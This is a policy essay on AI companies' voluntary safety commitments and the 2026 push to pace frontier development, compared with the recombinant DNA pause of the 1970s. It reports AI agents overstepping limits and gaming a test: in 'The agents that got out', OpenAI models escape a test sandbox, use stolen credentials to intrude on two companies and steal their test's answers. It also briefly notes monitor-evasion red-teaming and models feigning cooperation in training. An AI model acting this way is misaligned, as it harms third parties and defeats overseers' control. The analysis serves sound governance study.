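In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held an AI conference at Asilomar. Participants voted on draft principles, and the organizers kept the 23 that had at least 90 percent support. Most of these Asilomar AI Principles describe values, such as shared prosperity and human control. Two bear directly on the events of 2026, that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that they should keep systems that can improve or copy themselves under strict control. Nobody defined "cutting corners" or "strict control", so nobody could show that a signer had broken either principle.

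Governments then asked for more specific promises. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments it had worked out with seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test a model before its release, to report publicly on what it could and could not do, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered much the same issues.

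In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed and four joined later. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

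A company safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and chooses tests that would reveal it. It also lists the safeguards it must have in place before it releases a model that does well on those tests. Anthropic named its grades of safeguards AI Safety Levels, after laboratory biosafety levels.

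These policies have sometimes changed what a company did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic itself had set the threshold, run the tests and judged the results.

### What the scorings found

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the public disclosures of all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

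A zero here may mean that a company said nothing about its security, even if it has some. Companies have good reasons to keep details of their defenses from thieves. The study is better evidence on the promises to report publicly, because a company that publishes nothing has not kept them.

The Seoul promises were easier to check because each company had to publish a document, and twelve had done so by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve on 65 criteria, many borrowed from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best parts of every framework would have reached only about 50 percent. This is a demanding standard for a kind of document that had existed for about two years. The scores also measure only the written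 policies, and a company might behave better or worse than its policy.

Even an apparent breach of the Seoul commitments had no consequences. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish the safety documentation until weeks later. That August, sixty British lawmakers accused it of breaking the commitments, and Google said it was keeping them. Britain and South Korea, which had hosted the Seoul summit, had not appointed anyone to decide who was right.

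### Companies rewrite their own rules

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had promised in its policy to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures did not keep up. In the policy's third version, it dropped the promise to stop on its own and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. Anthropic also added regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some reports.

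Kaplan's argument is partly reasonable. If one careful company stops and four others carry on, the world gets nearly the same models from less careful people. But the promise was meant to hold despite competition, and competition had now led both companies to loosen their rules. Anyone who relied on the 2023 policy's promise to stop had no way to hold Anthropic to it.

Some months later, in June 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic had supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that mostly required companies to disclose their safety procedures, but Amodei wrote that the risks had become clear enough to go beyond disclosure. He proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which qualified outsiders would test the most powerful AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological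 weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

### The agents that got out

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the models reached the internet through a previously unknown security flaw. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the cybersecurity test they were being given. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realized that its own test was the source. The models also got into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

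The incident tested OpenAI's safety framework, which has a top tier of risk called "critical", at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed that threshold. When Nolan wrote in late July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Altman said that the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, and Kahn (2026) put the length of the pause at two weeks in Fortune's AI newsletter. OpenAI therefore did roughly what its framework prescribes for a critical risk, without saying whether it thought the risk was critical. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company paused because of the written rule or because its executives were alarmed.

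On July 28 employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By that evening it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total soon passed 1,200. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of safety at Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that the world lacked the tools to pace AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down.

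The statement came from staff, but Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. This suggests that the companies themselves wanted a slowdown that applied to everybody, and it weakens the case that the statement was a revolt by worried employees.

The signers were specifically worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Each generation might then arrive faster than people could check it. In June Anthropic had disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making a system's goals match its developers' intentions) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much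 longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Some lawmakers thought the companies should act without waiting for Washington. On September 4, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all the leading laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

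Eight days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also thought that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable might take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

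He also explained why he had not supported earlier calls for a pause, such as the open letter of 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or mount an attack, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Current models do misbehave in ways that people can study. If a slowdown bought a year or two, he wrote, researchers could use it to reduce the risk greatly. He proposed three steps:

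- Embedded evaluators: each company gives a team of outsiders the access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
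- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The replies came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right." Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces Altman's post, in which he also promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access.

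None of the four men specified a pace. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training, and that any slowdown among democracies should be limited to the lead American companies held over Chinese ones. A larger slowdown, he argued, would let Chinese projects pull ahead. A company could honor that commitment and still move very fast, because outsiders can't easily tell how large the lead is.

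Critics distrusted the motive as well as the plan. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the proposal was "another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favor the companies already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could start a race to the bottom. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

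Sacks's dare was a fair test of sincerity, but it was hard to pass for the reason Kaplan had given in February. In his answer, Amodei distinguished admitting inspectors, which Anthropic could do alone, from steps it would take only with others.

### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. A company may decide by itself to build more slowly and explain its decision in public, but agreeing with its rivals to do the same can be illegal even if their purpose is safety.

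On September 18, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

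The suit looks weak on the public facts. Plaintiffs in such cases must show an agreement, and courts do not infer one merely because rivals took similar positions at about the same time. The closest thing to a mutual promise was Altman's remark that OpenAI would "do the same" about evaluators, which concerns inspection, not output. But a weak suit can still discourage the companies from talking to each other, which the plan depended on. A formal pacing agreement like the one state lawmakers had requested two weeks earlier would give plaintiffs a far better case, and state legislators cannot exempt the companies from federal law.

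Antitrust specialists generally don't favor a waiver either. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust*, in which experts answered a question about a waiver. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test methods or incident reports, but it is less likely to cover a joint limit on how fast models improve, which is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

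### Trump tells the companies to police themselves

President Trump began his term by ordering officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. But by the summer of 2026, his administration was using existing powers to intervene, with few published rules. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

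Trump still resisted new safety law. On September 29 he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed that developers of the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

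1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted no legal duties, and the accord mentioned future law only in a line that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into regulation. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation made official. Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks presented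 it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The accord's signers promised to monitor and audit their models but made no promise about speed, the subject of the September debate. The accord did extend the idea of outside evaluators to Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had not joined the September 12 exchange. It also gave the regular meetings a president's approval, although that does not change antitrust law.

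Trump also refused the global part of Amodei's plan, at least in name. He rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with its leader, Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Amodei later applauded one result of the visit, a hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. The hotline helps after an accident but does not slow developers in either country.

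### Evaluators inside the companies

The proposal for embedded evaluators has moved fastest, because a company can adopt it without its rivals. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic had also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents had attacked. METR sent six people, and Anthropic gave them equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

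A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had answered no to the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* He argued that METR had too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave them, and that the two organizations were too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a building with some laboratory staff. Gyges thought the rules for accountants would require many METR staff to step aside. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but banks cannot dismiss those supervisors.

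The first results support part of this criticism. On November 5 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

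So readers learned that there was a gap and roughly where it was, which is more than they would usually learn from a company's own report, but they could not check the reasoning. Anthropic's excuse is hard to dismiss, since publishing methods for faster AI research would work against pacing. A government inspector could see the same evidence without publishing it and, unlike METR, could act on it.

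Two researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's October 2026 report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describes several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. It now monitors all of these runs for its most capable models. This is the clearest case so far of outside access leading a company to find and fix a weakness.

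Progress on pacing itself is harder to see. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following his proposals voluntarily and hoped to formalize them. He now wanted legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported much of the program but objected to Amodei's strategy, which assumes that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt better practices. Mowshowitz replied that a leading company also makes its rivals race faster, which is not worth it if even the best practices are far from adequate.

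### Which practices are becoming law

California was the first state to turn the company frameworks into a legal duty. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to publish a report with each new advanced model, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. But each company still writes its own framework, and may weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore require a company to disclose a change like Anthropic's February revision, but would not prevent it.

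The European Union's AI Act is more specific about what developers must do. Those with the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce the largest risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which includes writing a safety framework much like those promised at Seoul. Most leading American developers signed the code. Meta refused and must show compliance another way.

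The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, compared three pending proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* on December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much their other provisions draw on the companies' own practices.

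Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so it is the closest of the three proposals to the testing that companies have volunteered since 2023. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An official would decide whether a model is too risky to release, a decision that companies reserved for themselves at Seoul. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, draws most on the events of this autumn. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

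| Practice | Voluntary version | Law or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic's policy, 2023; Seoul, 2024 | SB 53; EU code of practice |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | White House, 2023 | EU AI Act; all three federal proposals |
| Holding back a model that is too risky | Seoul, 2024 | All three federal proposals, with approval before release in the MONITOR Act |
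| Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic, 2026 | SAFE AI Act |
| Limiting the speed of progress | Amodei's essay, 2026 | SAFE AI Act |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Amodei accepts liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care, so he may find this provision too broad. He and the sponsors agree on the disputed question of state laws. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, and he wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can build on.

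Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be the middle of 2028 if Congress passed it this month. In September, Amodei estimated that the danger he was most worried about was six to twelve months away.

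## What does the recombinant DNA record predict for AI's voluntary rules, and where does the comparison fail?

AI companies are asking for a slowdown that no law yet requires. Biologists in the 1970s also had to limit their own work before any law could do so, and AI policy researchers have drawn lessons from them since at least 2015.

### What earlier comparisons concluded

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) makes the most detailed comparison. Grace wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, which wanted to check whether the familiar account of Asilomar as a success was true (MIRI, 2015). Grace interviewed Berg and Baltimore, and asked whether Asilomar shared six features that made preparing for AI risk look unpromising: a danger unlike earlier ones, little concern among leading scientists, a complicated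 argument for the danger, a solution useful for little else, few chances to learn from mistakes, and action at least fifteen years before the harm.

Recombinant DNA resembled AI fairly well in its novelty, its complexity and the lack of safe ways to learn from mistakes. But in 2015 AI researchers seldom led the work on AI risk, while leading biologists had raised the alarm about their own field. The scientists at Asilomar were also discussing experiments they could already do, while the AI dangers discussed in 2015 were distant. Both differences have since shrunk. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the July 2026 statement on pacing, and its signers were worried about systems their companies are building now.

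Grace concluded that informal pressure among scientists had worked well. She listed eleven factors that participants or observers thought had mattered, including support from funders, fear of lawsuits and legislation, and *The Andromeda Strain*, a 1971 film about a deadly microbe. She also wrote that companies had apparently always followed the guidelines, and quoted Baltimore's recollection that everyone in industry obeyed the RAC. That finding is too generous, because by the 1987 estimate about half of the companies had not registered a safety committee with NIH, and nobody knows how well those companies followed the guidelines.

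In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked for a pattern across several technologies during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies risks from advanced AI. Loke spent one or two hours on each of 20 possible cases and scored them on how far private actors had led the effort, whether it concerned harm to outsiders, and whether it involved a technology. Harm to outsiders counted half as much as the other two criteria. Seven cases scored as similar to AI, and Loke dropped one for lack of information. The most successful of the remaining six were Asilomar and the campaign by Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany.

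Five conditions seemed to favor self-governance: a danger people find plausible, a government that might step in, a small field, support from gatekeepers such as journals or large customers, and support from respected scientists. Governments usually later turned the private rules into official ones.

Loke called the ratings subjective and doubted that so few cases, many of them from biotechnology, would generalize. The six cases also can't show what makes people more likely to try to set rules, because somebody tried in all of them. Loke would have needed to include fields where nobody did. The study is better evidence about what helps an effort succeed once it has started, because some of the six failed. For example, few nanotechnology researchers found the danger plausible, and the effort in that field came to little.

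Stix and Maas (2021) argued in *Bridging the Gap* that experts influence policy more when they act together. They cited recombinant DNA as a success and nanotechnology as a field whose experts quarreled in public and missed their chance to influence policy. They hoped that people worried about AI's present harms would cooperate with people worried about its distant dangers on policies both groups wanted. The biologists are an imperfect example, since they agreed on a principle but argued about nearly everything else, and Cohen, Watson and Lederberg all voted against the Asilomar statement.

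In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) compared the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles with the 1975 meeting and criticized both for having invited experts write the principles and present them to the public. They thought the AI version was worse because publicly funded researchers led the 1975 meeting, whereas many of the people behind the AI principles had a financial stake in the technology. The biologists also discussed risks they understood, while the AI principles focused on speculative future dangers and neglected existing harms such as discrimination and surveillance.

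Blue and Hogan also recall that many of Asilomar's original organizers attended a meeting in 2000 to review its legacy. The participants agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had polarized and commercial interests had grown. Blue and Hogan's complaint about financial stakes is even stronger now that companies write their own safety rules. Their complaint about speculation is less convincing now that OpenAI's agents have broken into two companies, though they could still reply that such incidents draw attention away from discrimination and surveillance.

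Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, makes the most favorable use of the precedent in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which argues that a country need not give up safety rules to win an AI race. Abiri cites Asilomar as proof that careful controls need not stop science, since biologists worked under graded containment for decades "without a single documented public health incident". But NIH had exempted most of the research within seven years of the conference, so most of those decades passed under light rules. There may also have been no incidents simply because the organisms were harmless.

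American public radio took up the comparison in the autumn of 2026. On NPR, *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) described the AI slowdown as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) followed the next day. In July, *America in a Test Tube 7* (Blizovsky, 2026), an article in Hebrew, had looked for lessons about AI in the Cambridge citizens' review rather than the scientists' meeting. Coral's *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* instead recommends the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all human DNA, as a guide to steering AI toward public benefit.

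NPR's description fits AI better than it fits the biologists of 1974. They also disliked waiting while rivals might not, but they were giving up only a few experiments for seven months.

### Six factors compared

NIH paid for most American recombinant DNA research, so within sixteen months of Asilomar it could make a version of the scientists' agreement a condition of their grants. No government agency funds the most advanced AI on that scale. The leading developers depend on investors and customers, so officials who dislike a company's safety rules have no grant to withdraw. Grace points out that the 1974 pause held before anyone enforced it, so a short pause may not need a funder. NIH funding mattered more in the years that followed. This difference in funding suggests that AI's voluntary rules will be weaker.

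The recombinant DNA record also suggests that the biotechnology firms of the 1980s, which could choose whether to follow NIH's rules, are a better model for an AI company than Berg's laboratory.

Large customers might partly take over the funder's role in enforcing rules. Loke says big drug companies pressed makers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. Banks, hospitals and governments that buy AI services could likewise insist on safety terms, though they would probably care most about harm to themselves.

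The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspected that the small size of the recombinant DNA field made agreement easier in 1975. The AI field is enormous, but Loke notes that only the groups trying to build the most capable systems may matter. Six companies signed the White House accord in September, so agreement in AI needs fewer parties than it did in 1974, which favors AI's rules for now.

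The advantage of having few participants may be brief. Berg told Grace that when his laboratory made its first hybrid molecule, most people thought the method was too difficult for more than a few laboratories. About a year later, the enzyme EcoRI made it easy. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The leading companies would have to renegotiate any agreement whenever a new developer caught up.

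AI companies were already selling their models when they wrote their safety frameworks, whereas at the time of Asilomar Stanford had filed its patent but nobody had a product to sell. Berg thought it decisive that the scientists' rules came before the products. In a passage quoted by Blue and Hogan, he urged publicly funded scientists to agree on regulation with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". He also told Grace that people lost interest in banning recombinant DNA research because of the prospect of commercial products. Commercial prospects can therefore weaken outside pressure for restrictions as well as a company's own restraint.

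Berg's warning about commerce is too broad. The companies that registered with NIH did better than universities on almost every safety measure in the 1987 survey. But NIH mostly asked them to handle organisms carefully and seldom asked them to give up a product. Commercial interests therefore probably favor AI rules on testing and security, which protect a company's reputation, and work against rules that limit speed, which could make the company lose its lead.

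Researchers could have volunteers swallow *E. coli* K-12 and measure how long it survived. Nobody can test loss of control over an advanced AI system as safely. OpenAI's models escaped during a test, and according to Axios, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, has described agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power. Researchers can study parts of that scenario in a closed environment, but a full trial would risk causing the harm they wanted to measure. Abiri also notes that models can feign cooperation during training, a problem that did not arise with bacteria.

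AI test results also go out of date, because developers keep replacing their models and a good result for one is weaker evidence about the next. E. coli K-12 was still the same strain in 1981 that volunteers had swallowed years earlier. Good evidence for relaxing the rules should therefore be harder to get in AI. That is a reason to keep strict rules for longer than NIH did, though it doesn't make companies more likely to keep them.

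**The threat of legislation.** Fear of outside control helped the participants at Asilomar agree, and Loke found the same pressure in several other cases. Congress then passed none of its twelve bills on DNA research, and the biologists' boldest proposals to loosen their rules came in 1980 and 1981, after the bills had died. In AI the threat is more credible, because California and the European Union already have laws in force. It is weaker in Washington, where President Trump has told the companies to police themselves. The threat of legislation suggests that practices named in a law, such as publishing a safety framework, will survive, but it gives much less reason to expect companies to keep promises that no law mentions.

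American biologists had little to fear from foreign rivals when they waited in 1974, because European researchers were waiting too and Britain was working out similar precautions. In AI, the fear of falling behind China affects almost every proposal. Amodei would have American companies slow down only as much as their lead allows. Axios described a consensus in the industry that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

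Verification might make companies more willing to slow down despite foreign competition. In *Pacing consensus*, the novelist Sloan (2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. Another of Sloan's posts quotes a developer's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals did so "in a verifiable manner". Biology is a discouraging precedent, since the Soviet Union used recombinant DNA in a weapons program while belonging to the treaty that banned such weapons. Foreign competition is the strongest reason to doubt voluntary limits on speed, but a much weaker objection to testing and incident reports, which take a company little time.

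### Five predictions and how to test them

The recombinant DNA record is useful for AI only if it yields predictions that could turn out to be wrong, and the table gives five. The end of 2028 would be a fair time to check them, though the one about the people who wrote the rules may take longer to test.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary rules last where a regulator, lender, insurer or large customer requires them | Companies keep the practices that laws or contracts demand and loosen the others | Several leading companies keep a costly promise, such as holding back a finished model, that no outsider requires |
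| People who wrote the rules later ask to relax them | Authors of company frameworks, or prominent signers of the 2026 statement, say that the danger was smaller than they thought and oppose compulsory rules | The same people still support binding rules after several years without a serious accident |
| Subjects left out at the start return only when outsiders or events force them back | The companies in the White House accord set joint standards for monitoring but none for speed | They agree on a speed limit that no government has ordered |
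| Outside reporting shrinks before precautions do | A company ends evaluators' access or its public risk reports but keeps its internal tests | Companies give outsiders more access as they grow more confident in their models |
| Much of the field stays outside a voluntary system | Developers with comparable models publish no safety framework | Nearly all of them publish one and let outsiders check it |

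The prediction about outside requirements has the best support. NIH's rules lasted where a grant or a Cambridge permit depended on them, and lenders who asked for the permit gave companies another reason to comply. In AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened promises that nobody outside the company could enforce. The part of the prediction about insurers is the weakest, because histories of recombinant DNA contain little direct evidence of what insurers did.

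A rule can get weaker when a government adopts it. After synthetic DNA makers agreed on screening standards, American health officials published their own version, which Loke found weaker than either of the two private ones. If Congress passes an AI law, its requirements will be worth comparing with the companies' existing frameworks.

Six years after he signed the 1974 letter, Berg wanted to dissolve the RAC. Grace suggests that scientists might turn against rules they wrote because they tend to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky, a tendency Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed. Robert Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, described a "shade" that comes over one's eyes when the problem affects one's own work. He thought he would probably have rationalized his worries away if his own work had been affected.

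Berg also had good evidence for changing his mind, because K-12 had proved safer than he feared. OpenAI and Anthropic cited competition when they loosened their rules. Competition can weaken rules even if the people who wrote them are as worried as ever, so these changes don't confirm that people who write rules become less worried about the danger. The table therefore requires a claim that the danger was smaller.

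Some subjects missing at Asilomar were taken up later, so it would be wrong to predict simply that missing subjects stay missing. Human genetic engineering reached the RAC about ten years after Asilomar, once doctors had begun to try it, and lawsuits forced NIH to look harder at the release of engineered organisms. By 2025 such releases were one of five themes at the anniversary meeting. An organizer of that theme wrote in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that thinking after the 1975 meeting had largely equated physical containment with safety. Biological weapons, however, stayed off the RAC's list because its members left them to the treaty.

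The obvious omission from the White House accord on AI is speed. If AI follows the pattern seen in biology, the issue will return through a legislature, a treaty or another accident.

NIH has twice cut back reporting while other safeguards stayed in place. It stopped collecting most memoranda on experiments in 1980 and reports on gene therapy trials in 2019. Each time, officials could argue that the reports duplicated other work or had little value. An AI company could easily say the same about its outside evaluators.

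The estimate that much of the field will stay outside the voluntary rules comes from the 1987 survey. Early figures from AI are similar. Only twelve of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by late 2025. Some of the others may not build models dangerous enough to need one, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

### One case, and a danger that did not appear

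Grace called Asilomar a single data point, and the later literature has added few others. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* defines an Asilomar as a process in which scientists call for a halt to research until a meeting can sort out the issues, and it counts at least two examples, with several other contenders. Loke, Abiri, and Stix and Maas all use the 1975 conference, so their agreement that it succeeded is not independent evidence.

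The larger weakness is that nobody knows whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines dangerous organisms escaping from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures that halve the chance. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm, but if a single escape would destroy civilization, they delay the disaster by about a month. She adds that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed, and she doubts that the scientists would have stopped a large part of their field over a moderate but unproven risk.

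Relaxing the rules was harmless in biology, but that outcome is a poor measure of how good the process was. Researchers who wanted fewer restrictions supplied much of the evidence and advice, and NIH reduced its oversight faster than the evidence justified. With a harmless organism, almost any process that ended in looser rules would have reached the right answer. The same process could seem just as sensible when applied to a dangerous technology, until the first disaster.

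Gene therapy provides a partial test. After Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial at Penn, the FDA used its legal power to stop the gene therapy trials there, which supports the prediction about outside requirements. Gene therapy later recovered, so a field can survive a serious failure of oversight.

Whether AI would offer the same chance to recover is disputed. Abiri argues that nobody could recall or correct a badly aligned system once it had enough power, and that nobody can withdraw a model's weights after publication. If so, the Asilomar method of starting strict and adjusting with experience would work only for errors that people survive and notice. That limit is in tension with Abiri's own use of Asilomar as a model. But recovery has been possible in at least one case, when Hugging Face contained the damage done by OpenAI's escaped agents.

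The 1970s record can also make people wrongly complacent about AI. Eminent scientists worried about recombinant DNA, and the epidemics they feared never came, as skeptics can fairly point out. But that danger was hypothetical from the start, whereas at least one kind of AI harm has already happened. It is uncertain how much worse such incidents could become.

### Why AI developers might want rules more than biologists did

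The comparison may also be too pessimistic, because AI developers have stronger reasons to want rules than Berg's generation did. A binding rule would restrain the rivals they fear. It might also protect the companies that are already ahead, which is what David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking. Biologists had less to gain from keeping others out, although some Europeans suspected the Americans of trying to do so.

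AI companies also face pressure from their own staff. In akrolsmir's saved copy, the July statement has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Companies cannot easily replace that many skilled people. Leading biologists campaigned against a federal law on recombinant DNA, whereas Amodei has asked for one on AI. In a passage Sloan quotes, Pachocki wrote that he expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established".

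*OpenAI's Two-Week Pause* (2026), a New York Times podcast episode, described the company's pause as the first known case of a major laboratory slowing down voluntarily. But OpenAI paused only part of its work, and only after an accident, whereas the biologists had stopped before one happened.

The signers of the July statement were not asking for an immediate stop either. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many of those he had spoken to "don't want a pause". He said the companies wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party.

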